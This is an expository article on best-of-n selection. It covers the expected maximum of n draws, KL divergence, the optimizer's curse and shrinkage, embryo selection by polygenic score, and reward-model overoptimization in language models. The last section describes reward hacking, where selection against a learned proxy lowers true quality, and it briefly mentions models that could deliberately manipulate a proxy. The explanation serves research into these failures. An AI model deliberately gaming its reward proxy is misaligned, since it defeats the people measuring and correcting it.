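# Best-of-n selection, order statistics and proxy overoptimization in AI

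## How high does the best of n random draws score?

Best-of-n selection is a way to get a good result from a random process by drawing n candidates, scoring each one, and keeping the one with the highest score. A photographer uses it when she takes twenty shots of a family and prints the one in which everybody's eyes are open. AI developers use it with language models, which usually give a different answer each time they receive the same question. A developer can have a model write 64 answers, score them with a second program, and show the user only the top one.

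The second program is typically a reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers build one by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number, then training the model on pairs of answers so that the answer people preferred tends to get the higher number. OpenAI used best-of-n with WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, choosing among only four answers gave a significant boost in human preference. Choosing among 64 beat a version of WebGPT trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself until high-scoring answers become more common, though the best-of-64 system could also visit many more web pages. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used up to 2,048 candidates.

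A reward model's scores contain errors, so picking the highest-scoring candidate selects partly for error as well as for quality. With or without those errors, how high the best of n independent draws is likely to score depends only on n and the distribution of the candidates' scores.

### The expected maximum

An order statistic is the value at a given rank in a sorted sample, and the maximum is the one at the top rank. If F(x) is the probability that a single draw is at or below x, then the maximum of n independent draws is at or below x with probability F(x)^n, because all n draws must be. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, n F(x)^(n−1) f(x), where f is the density of a single draw. The factor n appears because any of the n draws can be the one at x, and F(x)^(n−1) is the probability that the other n − 1 all fall below it.

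For the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the usual symbols for f and F are φ and Φ. The expected maximum, m_n, is then

m_n = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

with the integral running over the whole real line. At n = 2 it comes to 1/√π, or 0.564. There is no general closed formula, but a computer evaluates the integral easily, and one table serves every normal distribution, because n draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ have an expected maximum of μ + σ m_n. Five draws from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 have an expected maximum of 10 + 2 × 1.163, or 12.33.

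Two shortcuts are in common use. One is the upper bound √(2 log n). The other is an approximation that Blom published in 1958,

m_n ≈ Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the score that a fraction p of draws fall below.

| n | m_n | Blom's approximation | Bound √(2 log n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.55 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.50 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.23 | 3.72 |
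| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.84 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.85 | 5.26 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.09 | 6.07 | 6.44 |

Returns diminish quickly as n grows. Going from 10 draws to 100 raises the expected top score by about one standard deviation, but a similar gain later on takes an increase from 10,000 draws to a million. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on best-of-n with noisy scores, shows that for normal tails, raising the score by one more standard deviation requires multiplying n by a factor that grows roughly like e^a, where a is the height already reached in standard deviations.

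### Where √(2 log n) comes from, and how far to trust it

The proof of the bound takes a few lines. Let M be the maximum of n standard normal draws X₁, …, Xₙ, and let s be any positive number. Then

e^(s m_n) ≤ E[e^(sM)] ≤ E[e^(sX₁)] + … + E[e^(sXₙ)] = n e^(s²/2).

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, since the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The second holds because the largest of n positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. The last uses the standard formula for the exponential moment of a normal variable. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives m_n ≤ (log n)/s + s/2. The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 log n), where it equals √(2 log n). Nobel (2023) points out in *Gaussian Extreme Values* that the draws need not be independent, so the bound also covers candidates that resemble one another.

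A good guess for the maximum of n normal draws is the level a that one draw in n exceeds. For large x, the probability that a draw exceeds x is close to e^(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)). Setting the exponential alone equal to 1/n gives a = √(2 log n). The neglected factor x√(2π) is not small (at x = 3 it makes high draws about 7.5 times rarer), but it grows only in proportion to x while the exponent grows with x². Its relative importance therefore fades as n grows, which is why the formula is right in the limit.

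The error shrinks very slowly as n grows. Putting the factor back lowers the estimate by about (log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n)), which is 0.60 at n = 1,000 and 0.43 at a billion. The bound is more than double the true value for two draws, and still 6% too high for a billion. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, urge statisticians to stop using √(2 log n) as an approximation unless n is "fantastically large". That seems right for anyone who needs a number, but √(2 log n) is better as a description of the growth, because there is a lower bound of the same form. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) quotes a result from the computer scientist Gautam Kamath that m_n is at least √(log n)/√(π log 2). This lower bound is exact at n = 2 and equals 0.48 times the upper bound for every n, so m_n is always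 between 0.48 and 1 times √(2 log n).

Blom's formula is better for calculating actual numbers, with an error of less than 0.03 everywhere in the table. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern compared a dozen methods in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* and found that Elfving's variant, which replaces 0.375 with π/8, is more accurate from about n = 48 upwards. Both give slightly low values for large n because they in effect look up the score that too large a fraction of draws exceed. That fraction is 0.625/n for Blom's formula and 0.607/n for Elfving's, but a result from DasGupta and colleagues shows that the correct numerator tends to e^(−γ), or 0.561, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

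The maximum M also varies from one batch of n draws to the next. For normal draws, its distribution approaches a Gumbel distribution once M is shifted and scaled. If b_n is √(2 log n) minus the correction above, then the probability that √(2 log n) × (M − b_n) is at most x tends to exp(−e^(−x)). The Gumbel distribution has mean γ, so m_n ≈ b_n + γ/√(2 log n). At n = 1,000 this gives 3.27, against a true value of 3.24. The standard deviation of M shrinks as n grows, and at n = 1,000 it is about 0.35 times that of a single draw. A developer who samples heavily therefore gets a high and fairly predictable winning score.

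### Other tails, other growth rates

All of this rests on the normal distribution's thin upper tail. Other tails give very different answers.

An exponential draw exceeds x with probability e^(−x). The n draws can be treated as the lifetimes of n light bulbs, each with a mean life of 1. If all the bulbs are switched on together, the first failure comes after 1/n on average, the next takes another 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which lasts another 1 on average. The expected maximum is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about log n + γ. Every tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3, however large n already is. The Gumbel limit applies here too, but the spread doesn't shrink as n grows.

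A Pareto distribution has a power-law tail: the probability of exceeding x is (x₀/x)^α, where x₀ is the smallest possible value. The level that one draw in n exceeds is x₀ n^(1/α), so the maximum grows as a power of n. With α = 2, quadrupling the number of draws doubles the expected winner. (Nobel's slides list the possible limit shapes for maxima, and there are only three. Power-law tails lead to a second one, and distributions with a hard ceiling, such as the uniform, lead to the third.)

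| Distribution of one draw | Expected maximum, n = 1,000 | Expected maximum, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Pareto, α = 2, x₀ = 1 | 56 | 1,772 |

The Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under an exponential distribution. *Heavy tails, extreme value statistics* (Grosskinsky and Southall, 2019) defines a heavy-tailed distribution as one where the logarithm of the probability of exceeding x, divided by x, tends to zero as x grows. This definition also covers milder cases such as the log-normal distribution, which results from exponentiating a normal variable. In Gwern's simulations, the best of 10,000 normal draws averaged 3.85, while the best of 10,000 log-normal draws averaged 49.7. Two scoring systems can therefore rank the same candidates in the same order but produce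 very different winning scores, so a high winning score means little unless one knows the tail of the distribution it came from.

### How far selection moves the distribution

The number n is a natural measure of how hard someone has selected, but it has no meaning for other methods, such as reinforcement learning. Researchers therefore use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), K, which compares any new distribution with the base distribution, the one that candidates come from before any selection. If p(y) is the probability density of an output y under the base distribution and q(y) its density under the new one, then

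K = E[log(q(y)/p(y))],

where the average runs over outputs from the new distribution. K is zero when the two are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A hard cut-off makes the simplest case. Suppose someone keeps drawing until an output falls in the top 1%. Every output in that 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before, and K is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

Best-of-n is a softer version of this. By the same reasoning that gave the density of the maximum, an output y whose score is s has best-of-n density n F(s)^(n−1) p(y), where F now refers to scores under the base distribution. The density ratio is

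q(y)/p(y) = n F(s)^(n−1).

Since F is at most 1, the ratio never exceeds n. Best-of-100 can therefore make an output at most 100 times as likely as it is in a single draw, whatever the scoring system.

K follows from the ratio. Let u = F(s), the fraction of base outputs that score no higher than y. Under the base distribution u is uniform between 0 and 1, and under best-of-n it has density n u^(n−1). So

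K = ∫ n u^(n−1) log(n u^(n−1)) du = log n + (n − 1) ∫ n u^(n−1) log u du,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The last integral equals −1/n, which leaves

K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The result does not depend on the scores. For large n it is one nat less than log n, the value for a hard cut-off at the top 1/n, because the best of n draws sometimes falls below that cut-off. K grows only logarithmically with n, so reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per question. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reached this level in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in their experiments on what happens to true quality under heavy selection.

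For several years researchers treated this formula as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better output's probability, from one half to one, so K never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula already gives 1.40 at n = 10 and keeps rising without limit. The derivation fails because the same output can appear more than once in a batch. The formula is exact when scores are continuous and there are no ties. For the discrete case, Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This error is usually negligible for long free-text answers, where δ is tiny,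 but the formula can be badly wrong for yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers.

We can also write the growth law for normal scores in terms of K. K and log n differ by less than one nat, so the difference between √(2K) and √(2 log n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

| n | K (nats) | √(2K) | √(2 log n) | m_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 1.18 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 2.15 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 3.03 | 2.51 |
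| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.72 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.47 | 4.69 | 4.27 |

The bound with K is the tighter of the two, especially for small n, and it also applies to methods other than best-of-n. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if scores under the base distribution have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then any method that moves the distribution by K, including reinforcement learning, raises the average score by at most σ√(2K). Shifting a whole normal distribution up by t standard deviations, for which K = t²/2, reaches this limit exactly. When scores are normal, best-of-1,000 achieves 94% of the maximum gain (3.24 out of 3.44 standard deviations) without any training. Real reward models seem to follow this law only loosely. Gao and colleagues found that their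 scores eventually grew roughly linearly with √K, but a straight line did not fit the whole curve.

Heavier tails allow higher scores for the same K. For exponential-type tails, Mroueh's upper bound has an extra term proportional to K, which matches the log n growth of the maximum of n exponential draws. For Pareto scores, the maximum grows as n^(1/α), which is roughly e^((K+1)/α). The winning score therefore grows exponentially with K, and a few nats of selection are enough to make it very large.

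## How much of the winner's score is real when scores are noisy?

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when a business estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate on average. This happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, because picking the highest estimate selects partly for error. They named the effect the optimizer's curse.

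The proof is short. Let S be an option's estimate and X its true value. Let b be the option that is truly best, and w the one with the highest estimate. Then

E[S_w] ≥ E[S_b] = X_b ≥ E[X_w].

The first step holds because no estimate is higher than w's, and the last because no true value is higher than b's. The middle step uses unbiasedness, which applies to b because the errors don't affect which option is truly best. It doesn't apply to w, because a large positive error makes an option more likely to win. The winner's true value is therefore lower than its estimate, on average, whenever there is some chance that b loses.

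In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have normal errors with standard deviation 1. The winning estimate is the largest of three standard normal draws, so it averages 0.85, all of it error. With 30 such options, the winner's average error would be about 2.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the option with the highest true value then wins more often, but they reduce it less than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced the earlier paper's figures for three options whose true values are Δ apart, after a reader found an error in the simulation.

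| Separation Δ | Chance that the best option wins | Disappointment, as printed in 2006 | Disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The misprinted figures are within about 0.01 of the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option. The winning estimate should instead be compared with the true value of the chosen option, which is lower than the best option's whenever the wrong option wins. At Δ = 1, the best option wins almost three-quarters of the time, but the winning estimate still exceeds the chosen option's true value by an average of more than half the standard deviation of the errors.

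### Splitting the winning score into value and error

For best-of-n selection, where the candidates come from one distribution, we can calculate exactly how much of the winning score is real. Suppose that each candidate's score is S = X + Z, where the true value X and the error Z are independent normal variables with mean zero. Let λ be the share of the variance of the scores that comes from true value:

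λ = Var(X)/Var(S) = Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Now split X into λS and a remainder, X − λS. The covariance of the remainder with S is Var(X) − λVar(S), which is zero, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the score is, and this includes the score that wins. So the winner's expected true value is λ times the expected winning score, which is m_n sd(S). This gives

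- expected true value of the winner = m_n Var(X)/sd(S)
- expected error of the winner = m_n Var(Z)/sd(S).

The winning score consists of true value and error in proportion to their variances. If both variances are 1, the standard deviation of the score S is √2, and the winning score is half true value and half error.

| n | Winning score | True value | Error | True value if scores had no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
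| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles both the overestimate and the winner's true value. A growing gap between score and true value therefore doesn't show that selection has started to do harm. In this model, selecting from more candidates always helps, but with other kinds of error it can lower the true value.

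The winning score is also a poor guide to the quality of the scoring system. If Var(Z) rises to 9 while Var(X) stays at 1, the best of 1,000 candidates scores 10.2 on average, more than twice as much as before, while its true value drops from 2.29 to 1.03. The score rises because extra noise spreads the scores out, which raises the maximum.

### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, and they describe it as "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the estimates, the decision maker writes down a prior, a distribution for how good options of this kind tend to be. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with each estimate. In the normal model with a prior mean of μ, this replaces the score S with

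μ + λ(S − μ).

This adjustment is called shrinkage, and it is stronger when the score is noisier. In the equal-variance example, λ is one half, so a winning score of 4.58 gives a forecast of 2.29, which is right on average.

A shrunken estimate is still right on average after selection because it averages over all the options that could have produced the observed scores. An unbiased estimate is right on average only over repeated measurements of one option whose true value is fixed. Someone who picks a winner knows the scores but not the true values, so they need an estimate that is right on average given the scores.

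If every option has the same prior and the same amount of noise, shrinkage corrects the forecast without changing the ranking. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) makes this point about the curse in general, saying that the naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will bring is too optimistic, but the decisions themselves are not bad. Gelman had published a paper on the problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler. It dealt with a long series of two-way choices, such as choosing between two treatments in each of many groups of patients. Averaging over many groups doesn't remove the bias. If the two treatments are equally good and each estimate has an error of standard deviation 1, the estimate for the chosen treatment is too high by 0.56 on average, and the mean of a thousand such estimates is too high by about the same amount.

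The choice itself can change when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and that label is practically exact. The other nine are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of those labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The question is whether to take the box labeled 60.

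Another reader asked how to do the correction mathematically. It can be estimated roughly from the nine labels, which average 48.6 and have a variance of about 72. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. That makes λ about 0.07, and the 60 shrinks to 49.4, slightly less than the certain 50. The commenter had actually put 45 coins in each of the nine boxes.

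The same adjustment applies to A/B testing, in which a company shows versions of a web page to random groups of users and keeps the one that does best. Another comment under the essay links to code that makes the adjustment with a hierarchical model, which estimates from the data how much the versions really differ and shrinks each result accordingly.

All of this depends on the prior, and several of the essay's readers rightly doubted that they would know which one to use. Suppose a developer assumes that Var(X) and Var(Z) are both 1, when in truth Var(X) is 0.25 and Var(Z) is 1.75. The scores have a variance of 2 either way, so they look exactly as the developer expects. For the best of 1,000 candidates, the developer forecasts a true value of 2.29 and gets 0.57. More scores from the same scoring system can't reveal the mistake, because they show only the sum of the two variances. The boxes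 were easier because the size of the noise was known. When it isn't known, someone has to measure it, either by scoring the same candidates again with independent errors or by checking how some of them turn out.

### A worked case: choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilization (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a clinic can choose among them by polygenic score, which adds up thousands of small genetic effects to predict a trait. This is best-of-n selection with a weak proxy and a small n. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates how much this selection could raise IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points.

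If a score predicts a share v of the variance in IQ across the population, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15√v points. Embryos of the same parents have only about half of the population's genetic variance among them, so their predictions have a standard deviation of 15√(v/2). A regression has already shrunk these predictions, which means that no further correction is necessary:

gain = m_n × 15 × √(v/2).

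Gwern pooled published estimates of how much of the variance common genetic variants could explain with unlimited data, and arrived at about a third. With v = 0.33 and ten embryos, the gain over a randomly chosen embryo is about 9 points, which is the ceiling for scores of this type. The best score available in 2016 had v = 0.035, which gives a gain of about 3 points.

Whether parents would gain more from a better score or from more embryos depends on how many embryos they have. Doubling v multiplies the gain by √2, or 1.41. Doubling the number of embryos multiplies it by 1.82 when going from two to four, by 1.38 from four to eight, and by 1.21 from ten to twenty. In Gwern's own table of m_n, doubling v therefore adds more than doubling the number of embryos from four embryos upwards, and he puts the median at around five. The table doesn't support his argument that the number of embryos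 matters more until far beyond the numbers seen in IVF. There is also much more room to improve the score than to add embryos. Moving from the 2016 score to the ceiling would triple the gain, whereas a couple with ten embryos would need roughly 300,000 to triple it with the 2016 score alone.

Losses during IVF reduce n. Some embryos have abnormalities or don't survive freezing, others fail to implant, and some pregnancies end in miscarriage. If only two embryos out of ten could have led to a birth, the child is in effect the best of two, and the gain from the 2016 score falls from 3 points to 1.1. Gwern modelled these losses for two real groups of patients and estimated feasible gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points.

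Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) reached similar figures in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* by simulating embryos from the genomes of real adults. With a score that explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ, they found a gain of about 2.5 points from five embryos, compared with 2.6 from Gwern's formula. They describe the gain as growing with √(log n), which implies that 1,000 embryos give only 1.7 times the gain of ten. The exact values of m_n give a ratio of 2.1, so the approximation is too pessimistic here, though hardly enough to change their conclusion.

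They also tested selection in 28 large families, with 9.6 adult children on average, by asking what would have happened if the parents had chosen the child with the highest polygenic score for height. This score was a much better predictor than the one for IQ, explaining about 25% of the variance in height. On average, the chosen child was taller than the siblings by about as much as the theory predicted. But the chosen child was the tallest in only 7 of the 28 families, and was below the family average in 5.

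Such misses are normal even with good scores, because the scores don't capture most of what determines the trait. A gain that is reliable across thousands of families can therefore go unseen in any one family. Karavani and colleagues calculate that if a score explained 30% of the variance in IQ and parents chose among ten embryos, the children would have an average IQ of 109, but 26% of them would still be below 100.

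Predictors have improved since then, and the argument is now about how well they work within families. Across a population, a score can partly reflect differences in upbringing that correlate with genes. Siblings mostly share an upbringing, so this part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing among them. Kirkegaard, an advocate of embryo selection, reported in the magazine *Aporia* in 2025 that the startup Herasight had a score explaining 16% of the variance. A difference of one standard deviation in the score went with a difference in test performance of 0.40 standard deviations between families and 0.36 within them. The published study, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), puts the within-family figure at about 0.45 after correcting for the unreliability of short tests. With ten embryos, replacing √v with 0.36 would give a gain of 5.9 points, and replacing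 it with the corrected figure would give 7.3.

The correction is right in principle, since parents presumably care about ability rather than test noise, but it is less certain in practice. Kirkegaard himself objects that one of the tests has only 13 questions, and that about half of what it reliably measures is not general intelligence.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev is much more sceptical. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in The Infinitesimal, he uses a large study of siblings to put a ceiling of 14% on the variance in IQ that any such score could explain within families, and says that the existing score explained 4.9%. Selecting from ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points at the ceiling and 3.6 at 4.9%. Herasight's uncorrected effect of 0.36 amounts to 13% of the variance, which would put its score almost at Gusev's ceiling. Either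 the company's score captures nearly everything there is to find, or one of the two figures is wrong. Kirkegaard favours a higher ceiling of 23%, before any correction for unreliable tests. The estimates in IQ points differ less than the tone of the debate suggests, and they all assume ten usable embryos, twice the typical number.

### The chance that the winner is the true best

The tallest child had the top score in only a quarter of Karavani's families. The chance that the top scorer is the best candidate depends on the correlation r between score and true value, which in the normal model is sd(X)/sd(S), the square root of λ. For two candidates, the chance of picking the better one is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so a correlation of 0.5 gives two chances in three. For larger batches, Gwern simulated how high r must be for the top scorer to be more likely than not the best candidate in *Calculating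 The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

| n | Correlation needed for an even chance | Largest share of score variance that can be error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 17% |

When true value and error have equal variances, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71. At that correlation, the top-scoring candidate has at least an even chance of being the best of six, but not of seven.

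For any correlation below 1, the chance that the top-scoring candidate is actually the best falls towards zero as n grows. Gwern writes that it approaches 1/n, the chance of a blind pick, but in his own simulations it falls more slowly. At a correlation of 0.25, the score finds the best of 10 candidates 17.9% of the time, 1.8 times the blind rate, and the best of 20 candidates 11.1% of the time, 2.2 times the blind rate. So a weak score's advantage relative to guessing increases with n.

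Gwern thinks the chance that the top scorer is the true best is usually the wrong thing to care about, because the runner-up is often nearly as good. The equal-variance example partly supports him. Among 1,000 candidates, the top scorer is seldom the true best, but its expected true value is 2.29 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.24 for the true best.

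## When does selecting harder make the true result worse?

In the normal model, a winner's expected true value keeps rising with n, even though part of its score is error. But in experiments with language models and learned reward models, the true value often rises to a peak and then falls. Optimizing a proxy past that peak is called overoptimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

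### Measuring the downturn

Measuring this effect precisely would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the true value, and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. After setting aside a tenth of the pairs for validation, they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used each proxy to pick the best of n answers from a language model, and measured the quality of the pick with the gold reward.

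One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model makes mistakes too. Results for single questions vary erratically like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

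Gao and colleagues fitted those averages with two formulas, writing d for √K:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Gold reward is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, with zero set at the average before any selection. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

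The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). Since K is about log n − 1 for large n, the peak comes at n ≈ e^(d² + 1). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 (illustrative values, not fitted ones), the peak is at d = 2.5, or n ≈ 1,400.

| n | K (nats) | Gold reward (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
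| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Best-of-100 gets 94% of the maximum, and drawing 43 times the optimal number of candidates loses only 7% of it. But the location of the peak is extremely sensitive to the coefficients. Halving β doubles the peak's height and moves it to about 200 billion candidates. A developer with a good proxy might therefore never reach the downturn with best-of-n, while one with a poor proxy might pass the peak and barely notice the decline.

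### What changes the curve

Larger proxies did better, and both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times made no difference.

The gold reward peaked at almost the same K, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, whether the language model writing the answers had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. The larger model started from a higher gold reward and gained less from selection.

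Reinforcement learning needed far more K than best-of-n to improve the answers and to overoptimize, so K is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Their curves look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a penalty on K during training raised the proxy score at a given K but not the gold reward, so it acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

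Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar humps in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard.

The main weakness of the original experiment is that it measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not any gap between people's labels and what people really want. Gao and colleagues add that reward models tend to resemble one another, so results with a gold model may not carry over to people. They also caution against extrapolating to models that could deliberately manipulate a proxy, which the models they tested were too weak to do. Noisy labels may make the true result peak at a much smaller n. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language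 Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that with 25% label noise, roughly the level of disagreement among real annotators, best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16.

### Regressional and extremal error

The normal model can't produce a downturn, because true value makes up a fixed share of the winning score. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this result and conclude that their curves must involve a different kind of noise or something other than noise.

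They describe the possibilities with terms from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), whose *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* lists four ways a proxy can fail, two of which matter here. Regressional error, the kind in the normal model, occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Extremal error occurs when selection reaches extreme cases where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

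A reward model can fail in the same way. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it may score longer answers higher without limit. Selection then favours answers longer than any in the training data, including many that are too long.

Gao and colleagues suggest that regressional error explains why the gold reward initially rises more slowly than the proxy score, and that extremal error is mostly responsible for β. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. β only measures how much the curve bends, and some kinds of pure noise bend it too.

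### Heavy-tailed error

Suppose that true values are standard normal and that the scoring system is exact for 999 candidates in 1,000. The remaining one gets a glitch, an enormous error drawn from a Pareto distribution, independent of the candidate's quality. The best candidate wins if the batch contains no glitches. Otherwise, the candidate with the largest glitch wins, and it is no better on average than a random draw. The winner's expected true value is therefore 0.999^n × m_n, where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

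| n | Chance of no glitch | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.00 |

The true value peaks at about n = 150 and then falls back to its starting level, even though the error is independent of quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If X and Z are independent, Z is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than usual), and the tail of X is sufficiently lighter, then the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold t falls back to the overall average as t grows. A high X is so much rarer than a high Z that a very high score almost always comes from a huge error and an ordinary true value.

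Their theorem is about thresholds, but it also applies to best-of-n. Given the second-highest score in a batch, the winner is a random candidate that scored above it, so the second-highest score acts as the threshold. This threshold rises without limit as n grows.

The opposite happens when the error has a light enough tail, such as that of a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues show that in this case, if X has no upper limit and is independent of the error, the average X among samples that pass the threshold grows without bound as the threshold rises.

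Heavy tails also make K an unreliable limit on reinforcement learning. Suppose scores exceed x with probability 1/x², so their average is 2. If training raises the total probability of outputs scoring above a million to one in 100,000, the average rises to 22, but K is only about 0.00015 nats, and nearly all outputs are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed score, the average can be made as high as one likes while K stays arbitrarily small.

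Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open models to check whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a chat model looked roughly normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for text with unusually high scores also found nothing extreme. These results are decent evidence against glitches as common as one in 1,000, but weak evidence against glitches at a rate of one in 100,000, which would still affect 45% of batches at n = 60,000.

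### When the winner is worse than a random pick

Independent error can erase the gain from selection, but it can't make the winner worse than a random draw on average. Let w(x) be the chance that a given candidate wins if its true value is x. A higher x raises the candidate's score and changes nothing else, so w never decreases. Each candidate wins with overall probability 1/n, which gives

E[true value of the winner] = n E[X w(X)] = E[X] + n Cov(X, w(X)).

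The covariance can't be negative, because w(X) never decreases as X rises. Best-of-n can therefore do worse on average than a random draw only if the error depends on the candidate's true value.

This dependence can be quite mild. Suppose half the answers are correct and worth 2, and the other half are wrong and worth 0. The scores have normally distributed errors with mean zero in both groups, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 2 for wrong ones.

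| n | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

Correct and wrong answers are equally likely to score above 4, since both need an error of two standard deviations. At higher scores, wrong answers are more common, and with enough candidates the winner nearly always scores in that range. So unbiased, light-tailed errors can still do serious harm. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the two tails in general and finds the same downturn for normal scores when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely. That condition seems realistic, because answers can be wrong in many ways, some of them very convincing.

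Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains the downturn that Gao and colleagues found, because the reward models Kwa's group tested looked light-tailed. They admit that OpenAI's models might have had heavier tails. The fitted curve for best-of-n eventually drops below zero, which independent error can't cause, but with the illustrative coefficients this happens only at about 200 billion candidates. Dependence still seems the more likely explanation, because errors like the preference for length are systematic and get worse as answers become more extreme.

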